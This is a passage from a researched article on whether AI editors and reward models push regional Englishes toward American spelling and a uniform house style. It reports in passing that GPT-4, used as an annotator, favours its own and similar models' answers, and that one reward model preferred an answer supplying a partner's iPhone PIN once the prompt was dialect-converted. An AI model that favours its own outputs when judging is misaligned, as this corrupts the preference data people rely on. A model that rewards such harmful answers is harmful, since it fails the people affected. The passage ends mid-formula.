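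Nayeem and Rafiei checked DiAlign on 1,500 short news passages, half from HuffPost's American news and half from the BBC's coverage of England. It identified the source correctly 93 per cent of the time. Their reported precision and recall imply that it mislabelled about one BBC passage in ten as American. American and English news also differ in subject matter, which may have made the task easier, even without the names.

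### What models write when asked a question

In the final test, ten models answered 300 search queries and 300 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each model answered each one twice in about 50 words, once "in English" and once "in British English". Nayeem and Rafiei left out questions containing any word on their list, so that the wording wouldn't steer the answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that DiAlign classed as American.

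| Model | Search queries, English | Search queries, British English | Reddit questions, English | Reddit questions, British English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79 | 45 | 77 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76 | 51 | 75 | 42 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76 | 42 | 73 | 38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75 | 47 | 69 | 30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69 | 46 | 68 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75 | 42 | 73 | 40 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 74 | 48 | 72 | 39 |
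| StableLM-2 1.6B | 74 | 70 | 73 | 67 |
| Velvet 2B | 73 | 69 | 71 | 68 |
| Falcon3 7B | 74 | 66 | 66 | 63 |

Every model defaulted to American English, including those from China, France, Britain, Italy and the United Arab Emirates. Asking for British English cut the American share to between 30 and 51 per cent for the seven larger models, but lowered it by less than eight percentage points for the three small ones. If DiAlign makes the same errors here as it did with the BBC, mislabelling accounts for at most about a quarter of the larger models' remaining American answers. The percentages don't show whether the rest had American spelling or British spelling with American phrasing.

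Because DiAlign relies on book frequencies, it also can't reliably distinguish Americanisation from a house style. If American publishers print more management books, for example, the stock phrases of those books will count as American. A model that writes like a management book would then look American even if it used British spelling throughout.

DiAlign can class a text only as American or British, even if the text is Indian or Nigerian. Developers have since replaced GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and most of the other models in the table. Answering a question also differs from editing, because a draft gives the model cues that a bare question lacks. A model that answers in American spelling might still leave "colour" unchanged in a letter.

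An older experiment suggests that such cues don't always work. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo reply to about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties, including Indian, Nigerian and Singaporean English. For every variety except American and African American English, the share of texts with American spelling was 13 to 43 percentage points higher in the replies than in the messages. For British English, the share with American spelling was 29 points higher in the replies, and the share with British spelling was 40 points lower.

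Replies to British messages kept 72 per cent of the British features that Fleisig and colleagues tracked. The figure was 16 per cent for Indian English, 13 per cent for Nigerian and 3 per cent for Singaporean. But all eight British grammatical features that the replies kept also occur in American English, so the high British figure is weak evidence that the model was following British norms.

These were replies, not edits, from a model now several generations old. However, *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) reports a similar finding by the linguist Christian Mair, that ChatGPT often reverts to American English after he has told it to keep to British.

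### Rewriting makes texts more alike

None of this explains why models also make heavy changes unrelated to American spelling. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) examined whether rewriting makes texts by different people more alike. The final version, published in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026, covers more than 880,000 texts. Rewriting reduced the variance of writing complexity by 21 to 50 per cent, according to Nature Asia's press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

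The complexity score averages five measures. Four describe how varied a text's vocabulary is, such as the share of its words that are distinct, and the fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so these falls in variance leave the texts typically 11 to 29 per cent closer to the mean.

In the main rewriting experiment, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts, all from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. One prompt asked the model to rephrase the text and the other asked for "the best syntax and grammar". Neither mentioned a style or a country. Sourati and colleagues compared each set of texts with its own rewrites, so the writers and topics were the same on both sides. The meaning also stayed nearly the same, with similarity scores above 0.95 in 87 per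 cent of cases, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the rewriting caused the fall.

In the 2025 preprint, the fall in variance was statistically significant in ten of the twelve combinations of model, prompt and source. When Llama 3 improved the grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose by 23 per cent, although that could be chance. The vocabulary measures also depend on text length, so a model that trims long texts could lower the variance without changing the style much. The experiment had no human editors for comparison, so it can't show how much of the fall any competent editor would have produced.

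The complexity score can't detect Americanisation, since changing every "colour" to "color" would not affect it. But Sourati and colleagues also had models rewrite speeches from the United States Congress, and the variance fell by 23 to 58 per cent in all six combinations of model and prompt. If the models only Americanised text, the variance in these speeches should have changed little. Some of the fall may come from modernisation, because the collection goes back to the 1870s.

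### What the time series can show

Most of the 880,000 texts come from a comparison over time, not from a rewriting experiment. Sourati and colleagues tracked the monthly variance of Reddit stories, American local news and research abstracts from 2018 onwards. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) describes a sharp drop when ChatGPT appeared, followed by a sustained effect. But in the preprint, only the local news shows a significant immediate drop. On Reddit, the variance declined gradually after the launch. In the abstracts, it had already been declining for years, and the decline became steeper.

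Timing alone can't establish the cause, because any other change after November 2022, such as in who was posting or what they wrote about, could have contributed. Sourati and colleagues used a Granger test, which checks whether past levels of AI use help predict the variance once its own past values are taken into account, with delays of 1 to 20 months. For the abstracts, AI use predicted lower variance at delays of 5 to 8 months. For Reddit it did so only at 14 months, and twenty tests at the usual threshold would produce about one such result by chance. For the local news, which had the sharpest drop, AI use didn't predict the variance at any delay.

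Even a clear result would show only that AI use helps predict the other series, because something else could drive both. The measure of AI use is also uncertain, since it relies on software that flags predictable prose. The time series is consistent with the rewriting experiment's findings but adds little evidence for them.

*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) compared research abstracts from different periods and then had one model rewrite them all. It reports that the rewriting weakened the traces of writers' first languages more than the change from one period to the next had. The paper treats this result as an upper bound because real researchers use these tools selectively, if at all, so the experiment probably overstates what has happened so far.

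### Is the house style formal?

A fall in variance doesn't show what the texts are converging on. The study by Abdulhai and colleagues gives the best evidence from editing. Even when asked for minimal edits to student essays, the models used 40 to 87 per cent more adjectives and 31 to 56 per cent fewer pronouns. People revising the essays typically changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5 per cent. The models also used more nouns, which makes prose more formal and less personal.

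Models also write this way from scratch. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) describes ChatGPT's essays as denser in information than human ones, with more nouns and more adjectives before them. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises an earlier study in which models trained to follow instructions used nominalisations (such as "implementation" for "implement") 1.5 to 2 times as often as people did, and present participial clauses ("reflecting a broader trend") 2 to 5 times as often. Neither finding is obviously connected to American English.

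The assistants' own style may also be narrow. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found less varied grammar and vocabulary in text from newer instruction-trained models than in human news writing or text from older base models. But the newer models differ from the older ones in more than their training as assistants, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training.

Researchers disagree about whether the style is formal. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, cites research that found AI-associated abstracts more informal than human ones, with more first-person pronouns and more lists. It adds that researchers don't agree on what informality consists of. The findings may differ partly because the original texts differ. A personal essay has more first-person pronouns to lose than an academic abstract does,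 so a house style of middling formality would make the essay stiffer and the abstract looser. Such a style would also explain why a model changes "Respected sir" to the less formal "Hello".

"Delve", the best-known word of the house style, isn't especially American either. In a large collection of online news, Ugwuanyi found that "delve into" occurred about 1.5 to 1.7 times per million words from 2018 to 2022, then 4.7 times in 2023. It was most frequent in Asian Englishes, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India. Those rankings include articles published after ChatGPT's release, so they may partly reflect where journalists use ChatGPT most. Still, adding "delve" to an American's report doesn't make it more American. Some commentators attribute such words, and the style's general formality, to the people who rated the training examples.

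### American spelling in a house style

The two explanations mostly concern different parts of a text, so both can be right. Suppose a manager in Pune writes, "Kindly tell me your favourite colour for the programme cover." A model with both tendencies might change this to, "Please share your color preference for the program cover." The spelling is now American, but "color preference" is the kind of noun phrase that models favour. An American colleague would be more likely to write, "What color do you want for the program cover?"

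There is strong evidence that AI assistants default to American spelling, although most of it comes from their answers rather than their edits. The evidence for American phrasing is weaker because it depends on DiAlign. Rewriting clearly makes texts more alike, and makes student essays more formal, but most of the rewriting experiments didn't record which variety of English the writers used. None of them measured both the shift toward American English and the shift toward uniformity in the same edits, which would require American drafts alongside Indian and Nigerian ones.

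Asking for British English therefore only partly helps a writer in Lagos or Delhi. It may bring back "colour" and "programme", but it doesn't tell the model to keep "kindly".

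## Do reward models score regional English lower?

Preference training could add to the American spelling and uniform style that a model learns from its training text. One test is whether reward models score "please complete the task" above "kindly do the needful".

Researchers check for such a preference with a paired test. They take two texts that have the same meaning but belong to different varieties, score both with the same reward model, and subtract one score from the other. The difference is the reward gap:

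$$\Delta = r(\text{standard}) - r(\text{regional})$$

A positive gap means the standard version scored higher. If the two versions mean the same thing, a gap that persists across many pairs must come from the wording.

Suppose four pairs of edits have gaps of 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 and −0.2, which average 0.2. Whether 0.2 is a lot depends on the reward model, because some spread their scores over a much wider range than others. Researchers therefore usually report Cohen's d, which divides the average gap by the standard deviation of the gaps:

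$$d = \frac{\bar{\Delta}}{s_\Delta}$$

The standard deviation here is 0.32, so d is 0.63. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the standard version scores higher in 58 per cent of pairs when d is 0.2, and in 79 per cent when d is 0.8.

Cohen's d measures how consistent a preference is, which is different from how much it would change an assistant. A reward model that gave every standard text almost exactly 0.01 more would have an enormous d. The effect on the assistant depends on the gap itself and on β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If RLHF fully maximised the quantity it aims at, it would multiply the odds of the standard edit over the regional one by

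$$e^{\Delta / \beta}$$

If a model starts out equally likely to write "please" and "kindly", a reward gap of 0.1 in favour of "please" would lead it to write "please" 73 per cent of the time with a β of 0.1, and 88 per cent with a β of 0.05. The relevant gap is between two answers to the same request, which few published tests measure.

### Seventeen reward models and African American English

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared how 17 open models with 2 to 20 billion parameters score Standard American English and African American English. Twelve are ordinary reward models. The other five are assistants trained with DPO, for which the score was log(π/π₀).

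Most of the texts came from RewardBench, a standard collection of prompts that each have a better and a worse answer. Mire and colleagues removed items that contained code, which left 1,843. They converted the prompts and answers into African American English with software that applies ten grammar rules and ten rules that respell words to reflect pronunciation.

The researchers first checked how often each model scored the better answer above the worse one. On the original texts, this accuracy ranged from 70 to 89 per cent. After conversion, it fell for all 17 models, by an average of four percentage points, and the fall was statistically significant for 12. For example, when a prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone, one model gave the higher score to a refusal. When the question became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the same model gave the higher score to an answer that supplied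 "1234".

Lower accuracy means that the scores are a poorer guide to which answer is better. It isn't a penalty on African American English, because both answers were converted. The test assumes that people would still prefer the same answer after conversion, which Mire and colleagues checked only on a limited sample.

They then tested for a penalty directly by comparing each answer's score with that of its converted version. All 17 models scored the standard version higher, with d between 0.44 and 1.03. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the standard version scored higher in roughly 67 to 85 per cent of pairs.

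The last test is the closest to editing, because the prompt stayed the same while the reply was in one variety or the other. Replies in Standard American English scored higher than those in African American English, whether the prompt was in Standard American English (d between 0.39 and 0.96) or African American English (d between 0.34 and 0.85). Writing in African American English therefore does little to change which variety the reward model favours in reply.

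That may not be a fault in a chatbot. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used their variety as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. But an AI editor works on the user's own words, and people who don't want a chatbot to use their variety may still want to keep it in their emails.

### Why human-written pairs gave a different result

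Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs of human-written texts. Most pairs consisted of a tweet in African American English and a paid worker's rewrite of it in standard English. Nine models scored the African American English versions significantly higher, six scored the standard versions significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. Values of d ranged from −0.65 to 0.34, where a negative value means that the model scored African American English higher.

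The three strongest preferences for African American English came from DPO models. Of the 12 ordinary reward models, five favoured African American English, five favoured the other variety and two favoured neither, and none of their effects was larger than 0.33. The human-written pairs are therefore better evidence that reward models have no common preference than that they favour African American English.

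Mire and colleagues attribute the mismatch partly to the kind of text. Reward models learn to score an assistant's answers to prompts, but the tweets weren't answers, so the researchers had to score each one as a reply to an empty prompt. Nobody knows how that affects the scores. Register may also matter, because African American English suits a casual tweet, but a careful answer about a medical test reads strangely once software has respelled it.

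The direction of the rewriting could matter just as much. In the RewardBench pairs, the standard text was the original and software produced the African American English version. In most of the human-written pairs, the African American English text was the original and a paid worker produced the standard version. Rewriting often leaves a text slightly stilted. A reward model that gave lower scores to stilted writing in any variety would score African American English lower in the first set and Standard American English lower in the second.

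The software produced some odd English, such as a converted answer that offers to review a user's blood test results if the user will "uploat" them. Few people would spell "upload" that way, though some speakers pronounce a final "d" like a "t". Linguistics students who speak African American English rated the respelling software's output on social media posts 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness.

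Mire and colleagues also used a classifier to estimate how closely the texts resembled African American English. Its average estimate for the better answers rose only from 6 to 10 per cent after conversion, compared with 39 per cent for the human-written African American English texts. The classifier was trained on tweets, so it would rate formal answers low in any case. Even so, the reward models most heavily penalised the texts that looked least like African American English, which suggests that they were partly penalising unnatural writing.

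### The same answer to a reworded question

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tests newer reward models, some of them much larger. Yang tested ten models from three developers, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on 1,200 reasoning problems written in both Standard American English and African American English. Each question came with the same correct answer in both versions, so only the question's wording changed.

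The gap differed significantly from zero for eight of the ten reward models. Five of those scored the answer higher after the standard question, and three scored it higher after the African American English one. The direction also depended on the kind of problem. The average gap across the ten models, where a positive number means a higher score after the standard question, was 0.43 for algorithms, −0.08 for logic, −0.14 for planning and close to zero for mathematics.

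The gap also depended on the starting model. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, built two of the reward models from versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The one built from the base model had a gap of 0.41, and the one built from the version already trained as an assistant had a gap of −0.19. Because the sign changed with the starting model, it is hard to describe the preference as a general bias against African American English.

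Yang calls the effects small, with d no higher than 0.25. That limit applies to averages across reward models for each kind of problem, where opposite preferences partly cancel out. Dividing each reward model's published t statistic by the square root of 1,200 gives a d for that model. The largest is 0.42, for a reward model that Skywork built from Qwen3 8B.

Even a large gap in this test wouldn't show that training discourages African American English. RLHF compares answers to the same prompt, so if a prompt's wording lowers every answer's score equally, the same answer still scores highest. The gap would matter only if it were larger for some answers than for others, and the test can't show this because Yang used one answer for each question.

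### Single words in Indian and Singaporean English

Yang also scored single tokens, each as the whole answer to the prompt "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens that occurred only in the regional version of a collection of texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than tokens that occurred only in the standard version, such as "Calculate" and "regardless" (d = −0.27).

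This part of the study uses texts that rule-based software converted into Indian and Singaporean English. The table gives the average d over the ten reward models. It also gives the ratio of the converted text's perplexity to the standard version's, where higher perplexity means the text is less predictable to a language model. A ratio of 4 means that the average token in the converted text had about a quarter of the probability of the average token in the standard version.

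| Variety | Isolated tokens (d) | Perplexity ratio of converted text |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | −0.24 | 3.1 |
| Appalachian English | −0.13 | 2.1 |
| Chicano English | −0.39 | 1.5 |
| Indian English | −0.03 | 4.0 |
| Singaporean English | −0.40 | 4.9 |

All ten reward models scored the Singaporean tokens higher than the standard ones. For Indian English, six scored the regional tokens significantly higher and three showed no clear difference. The tenth, which Skywork built from Gemma 2 27B, scored the standard tokens higher (d = 0.57). That one result brings the average close to zero.

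These figures provide very little evidence about editing. A word such as "needful" would be among the Indian tokens only if the software had inserted it. "Regardless" is also a poor answer in any variety of English to the question of what the greatest thing ever is, so some of the difference may come from the tokens' meanings. The study has no results for Nigerian English.

The perplexity ratios are a reason for caution about any future test that relies on converted text. The converted Indian English had about the same ratio as standard text with random characters inserted at a rate of one in twenty, which was 4.4. A low reward for such text wouldn't show that a reward model penalises the English of a lawyer's letter from Delhi. But perplexity probably doesn't fully explain why Mire's two sets of pairs gave different results. The human-written African American English tweets, which most of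 the reward models did not mark down, had a ratio of 2.9, close to the 3.1 for Mire's converted text.

### What reward models inherit

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so it may inherit that model's difficulties with a variety of English. Yang looked for such difficulties at earlier stages. Tokenizers split African American English into about 0.07 more tokens per word than standard English, but the converted Indian and Singaporean texts usually came out shorter than the standard ones. Making nine models read text character by character did not consistently narrow the gap in reasoning accuracy between standard English and the other varieties, so tokenization is not the main cause of that gap.

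Base models also had higher loss on the African American English problems than on the standard English ones. The gap averaged 0.56 per token, so a standard English token was about 1.75 times as probable.

Yang then calculated the gradient for each text, which is the direction in which training on that text would adjust the model. The gradients for a problem and its African American English version had a similarity of only 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated problems in Standard American English. Deleting 15 per cent of the characters in a standard text had about the same effect as changing its variety of English.

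This suggests that differences between the varieties exist before any preference training. Yang trained no models, so the study can't show how much each stage of training contributes to them. The reward results show that text given a lower probability by the base model doesn't reliably get a lower reward.

### Language models as judges

Developers also use ordinary chat models to compare answers, and sometimes train on the models' choices instead of human ones. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models, Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini, on the 2,019 pairs of tweets that make up most of Mire's human-written set. Each model rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, politeness and articulation.

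All three models rated the standard versions higher on good traits and lower on bad ones. The effect size (d) for articulation was between 0.59 and 0.69. The differences generally grew when the models rated both versions side by side, and the average d for DeepSeek-V3 rose by 52 per cent. Labelling each tweet's variety mostly widened the differences further in these side-by-side ratings.

The chat models agreed about texts on which the reward models had disagreed, probably in part because of the question the chat models were asked. Asking how articulate a tweet is invites a judgment about standard English, whereas the reward models in Mire's test received no question. A request to make an email "more professional" may invite the same judgment. The increase in the side-by-side ratings is a concern because preference data usually come from comparing answers this way.

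Research comparing whole languages also suggests that the scoring format matters. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports that reward models gave English the lowest average score of the languages tested when the content was identical. But in *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), judges compared answers in different languages side by side, and most preferred the English answer whether or not it was correct. The two papers used different materials, and neither compares varieties of English. Still, a reward model or judge that seems fair when it scores texts one at a time may not be fair when it compares them directly.

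### Essay graders

Some of the clearest evidence that AI judges penalise phrasing comes from grading. In Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, the researchers wrote 20 answers in each of three subjects, then made three altered versions of each answer. Two open models graded them out of 10 under instructions to ignore grammar, style and non-standard English. In mathematics and programming the changes mostly cost little. In essays, both models deducted marks for all three:

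| Change to the essay | Marks lost, Llama 3.3 70B | Marks lost, Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| "Non-native" phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The "non-native" phrasing lowered scores at least twice as much as the grammar errors did. Jadhav and colleagues, who work in Pune, illustrate this phrasing with a mathematics answer: "We subtract 5 from both the sides: 2x is becoming 8." "Both the" and the wider use of "-ing" forms are familiar features of Indian English, so some of what they call non-native may be ordinary usage in India. But the researchers wrote all the texts themselves, and they may have altered some versions more heavily than others.

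Larger tests on real essays don't show a uniform penalty for Indian writers. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) trained Gemma 3 27B to grade essays and ran it on 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants. There were 1,100 essays for each of 11 first languages. Human examiners had already placed every essay in a low, medium or high band, so Gayed could compare essays within the same band.

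Within the bands, essays by Hindi speakers scored 0.29 standard deviations above average, and those by Telugu speakers scored 0.10 below. German speakers had the highest scores, at 0.55 above average, and Japanese and Korean speakers the lowest, at 0.34 below. Gayed suggests that the model may respond to traces of the first language unrelated to quality, or that the bands may be so broad that some groups really do write better within them.

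The published figures favour the second explanation. Across the 11 languages, a group's score within the bands correlates at 0.94 with the share of its essays that the examiners placed in the high band. That share was 58 per cent for Hindi speakers and 32 per cent for Telugu speakers. Groups with many high-band essays probably also have more essays near the top of each band. But if the examiners were biased, the model could have learned the same bias and produced the same correlation.

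*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) found that GPT-4o also made larger errors in scoring essays by non-native writers when it correctly identified them as non-native. The study used a collection of more than 25,000 student essays and had GPT-4o score each essay and guess the writer's first-language background. But writers who are easy to identify may also write essays that are harder to grade, so the guess itself may not cause the errors.

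### What this means for Indian and Nigerian English

No published study appears to have tested reward models on naturally written Indian or Nigerian English, or on two edits of the same email. The closest evidence for Nigerian English is Agbeleoba's test of GPT-4 as a judge, which covered only four news texts. For Indian English, the closest evidence comes from job interviews.

In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash assess transcripts of interviews with 99 Indian and 95 UK job seekers, after replacing names and places with neutral labels. Both models gave the Indian transcripts lower scores for hireability, overall impression and storytelling. On a five-point scale, the difference was still 0.44 points for hireability and 0.83 for storytelling after the researchers adjusted for sentence length, range of vocabulary and several other features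 of the language.

The two groups differed in more than their English. The Indians were all students aged 18 to 23 from the researchers' own university, while half of the UK group were 30 or older and may have had more work experience to talk about. The transcripts came from speech-recognition software, which can make more mistakes with Indian accents. Rao and colleagues checked 30 per cent of the transcripts and found that most errors involved names, but smaller mistakes could still have lowered the scores. The test also wasn't paired, because the candidates gave different answers, so it can't separate the effect of their English from the effect of their answers' content.

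The results for African American English don't transfer easily to Indian and Nigerian English either. Formal writing in these varieties mostly keeps standard grammar and differs in vocabulary, set phrases and politeness. A reward model that marks down a missing "is" might not mark down "kindly", and might even score it higher for being polite. African American English has also long been a target of racial prejudice in the United States, and a reward model could learn that prejudice without learning one against Indian English.

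The missing test would be simple to run. Researchers could take two of Navneet and colleagues' rewrites of the same email, one that keeps "kindly" and one that replaces it with "please", and edit them so that they differ only in that word. They could then have a reward model score both as answers to the same request to make the email more professional.

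## Whose judgments do the preference data record?

A reward model that scores "please" above "kindly" learned to do so from choices between answers. These choices often come from annotators, who compare answers for pay, usually through an outsourcing company. The developer picks the requests and answers they see, writes their guidelines, and may hire only people who tend to agree with its own staff. For science or code, developers look for raters with expert knowledge. Users also contribute when they click thumbs up or down, and some developers have another language model compare the answers.

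Users who rate an answer with a thumbs up or down at least know who will read their email. But the rating applies to the whole answer, so a manager in Chennai who likes the tidier paragraphs may approve an edit without noticing that it removed "kindly".

### OpenAI's forty contractors

The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes hiring about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary survey. The published nationality percentages are consistent with 18 answers: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans, and one each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. None was Kenyan or Nigerian, though about half the team didn't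 reply. The results also cover gender, ethnicity, age and education, but not first language. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), 30 per cent of the annotators surveyed were Filipino.

Candidates for the annotator job ranked several answers to the same request, and OpenAI compared their rankings with its researchers' own. The rough cutoff was 75 per cent agreement. A candidate who preferred "kindly" where the researchers preferred "please" would therefore have been slightly less likely to be hired. The researchers also wrote the instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they were training the model partly on their own preferences.

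Their instructions for the final evaluations ask for "clear language" and for sensitivity to "internationality", for example that "football" shouldn't mean American football and "the president" needn't be the American one. Both examples concern what an answer refers to, and the published excerpt gives no guidance on which variety of English to use. For close calls, annotators had to consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which favours the register of customer service. About 7 per cent of the prompts in the paper's breakdown by category asked for rewriting. One sample prompt shows "She no go to sleep" corrected to "Standard American English" and then gives the model another sentence to correct in the same way, so the standard was specified in at least some requests.

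Ouyang and colleagues checked whether InstructGPT had merely learned the tastes of its own annotators. New annotators who had produced no training data and had not gone through the screening also strongly preferred it to its predecessor, GPT-3. Reward models trained on the choices of four fifths of the annotators predicted those of the remaining fifth 69.6 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for the annotators they had learned from. So the model wasn't relying on a few people's quirks. But the new annotators came from the same two suppliers, and the researchers don't report dividing anyone by country, so the check would not have detected a preference common to the whole workforce.

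### Thousands of annotators, and what happens when they disagree

More recently, the chip company NVIDIA released 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *HelpSteer3-Preference*). Scale AI recruited the annotators for general requests, science and code, and the translation company Translated recruited those for a multilingual part covering 13 languages other than English. Kenya and Nigeria appear only in the country list for the multilingual part, so there is no sign that anyone there compared answers in English.

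Annotators for science needed a relevant degree, those for code needed software engineering experience, and those for the multilingual part had to be fluent in the language. General requests, which would normally include polishing an English email, had no extra requirement. No part of the work required knowledge of Indian or Nigerian English.

Three to five annotators rated each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those three were too far apart. Suppose the first answer keeps "kindly" and the second says "please". If three Americans rate the pair 2 and two Indians rate it −2, the procedure keeps the three 2s and records a clear preference for "please".

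Removing odd ratings makes sense if they come from carelessness, and Wang and colleagues suggest that large disagreements mean the task was too subjective or that annotators missed something. For regional usage, though, the disagreement is the useful information. A reward model already has trouble telling a mild general preference from a split between two communities, and removing these ratings erases the split before training starts.

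AI judges avoid the problem of hiring people but have a bias of their own. Wang and colleagues note that two earlier public collections, UltraFeedback and Nectar, used GPT-4 as the annotator, and that GPT-4 tends to rate its own answers, and those of models trained to respond like it, more highly. This bias could spread a house style from one model to the next even if no human annotator preferred it.

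### What PRISM recorded

Most preference data don't include enough about the raters to show whether their backgrounds matter. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this by recruiting 1,500 English speakers and recording each person's age, gender, education, ethnicity, religion, proficiency in English, and countries of birth and residence. The participants were born in 75 countries and, according to MLCommons' *Introducing PRISM*, took part from 38.

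In late 2023 the participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models on subjects they chose, and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Kirk and colleagues gave them no guidelines about what makes an answer good, so their ratings are closer to people's own preferences than OpenAI's ratings were.

The models ranked differently among different groups of raters. Compared with the overall ranking, Mistral-7B rose seven places among participants from Africa, Llama-7B fell seven among those from Asia, and PaLM 2 fell four among those from the United States. Some of this may be chance, because rankings based on random samples of 100 people also varied a good deal. Participants also discussed different subjects, and some models did better on controversial subjects than on everyday ones.

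Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting small groups pick one model for everybody. When only men chose, other people tended to get a model they liked less. Even the most popular model in the American sample had a 45 per cent chance of being a participant's favourite among the four or so on offer.

PRISM is good evidence that it matters who does the rating. It is much weaker evidence about editing, because participants mostly discussed subjects like religion, relationships and abortion, and none compared two versions of an email. Kirk and colleagues also acknowledge that the sample leans White, Western and educated.

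### Did African annotators teach chatbots to "delve"?

In April 2024 the Guardian journalist Alex Hern suggested that ChatGPT may use "delve" so often because of where its annotators live. Companies outsource annotation to African countries where English is widely used in business, and the word may be more common in the English of those annotators, particularly in Nigeria. If so, the model learned "delve" from African English, and readers in Britain and America mistook it for a sign of machine writing.

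In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched the International Corpus of English, a set of matching text collections from different countries, and found no variety in which "delve" and 20 other words typical of ChatGPT were especially common. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because most of the collections are too small to show a moderate difference between countries. They have about a million words each, and "delve" appears only once or twice per million words of ordinary text. In Ugwuanyi's news data, "delve into" was most frequent in Asian Englishes rather than Nigerian English.

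Juzek and Ward also asked 201 people in India to choose between research abstracts with and without such words. Overall, participants showed no significant preference. When "delve" came in the first sentence, they preferred the abstract without it, perhaps because they already associated the word with ChatGPT. The researchers had also required ChatGPT to include the words, which may have made those abstracts worse.

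Juzek and Ward improved the design in a follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025). They first had the base model and the trained assistant versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 medical abstracts. The assistant used "underscore" 125 times per million words, compared with 4 for the base model, and "nuanced" 51 times, compared with less than once. They then had the assistant write many versions of the same abstract, and paired versions containing many of these words with versions of similar length containing few.

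Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people, 90 per cent of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, and excluded nearly half for failing attention checks, rushing or leaving early. The remaining participants preferred the version with more of the assistant's words 52.4 per cent of the time. They call this result highly significant, but their simplest test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, even though each person gave up to 20.

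They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between abstracts. It gives the same 52.4 per cent, with a z of 33.2. But that z tests whether the share differs from zero, and the question is whether it differs from a half. The z implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4 is only 1.5 standard errors above 50, with a p-value of about 0.13. The preference may be real, but the evidence for it is fairly weak.

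A preference that small could still matter. By the Bradley-Terry formula, 52.4 per cent corresponds to a reward gap of 0.096. OpenAI set β, the strength of the penalty for drifting, at 0.02 for InstructGPT. At that setting, a model that had written the wordier version half the time would write it 99 per cent of the time if training fully maximised the objective. In practice, training stops short of the maximum, so the change would be smaller.

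No Americans or Britons rated the same abstracts, so none of this shows that the preference is specific to African raters. Juzek and Ward leave open whether it comes from the raters' variety of English, their age or the task itself. Age could matter because annotators tend to be young and most of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. The task could matter because someone skimming an unfamiliar abstract may take "intricate" and "underscore" as signs of quality, wherever they grew up.

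### Llama before and after the Nigerian shutdown

*Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* (Chooi 2026) uses a natural experiment to try to isolate the effect of Nigerian annotators. In March 2024 Scale AI cut off workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan from Remotasks, its annotation platform. Meta released Llama 2 before the shutdown, in July 2023, and Llama 3.1 after it, in July 2024. If Nigerians helped to train Llama 2 but not Llama 3.1, then post-training (everything that turns a base model into an assistant) should have moved only Llama 2 towards Nigerian English. Chooi left out Llama 3, which came out only six weeks after the shutdown.

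Chooi had the base and assistant versions of both models answer two standard sets of prompts, then compared the answers with about 400,000 words of written Nigerian English and a sample of several million words of American English. The comparison uses bigrams, or pairs of neighbouring words. "It is not" contains two, "it is" and "is not". If P and Q are the shares that each bigram has in two texts, and M is the average of P and Q, the Jensen-Shannon distance is

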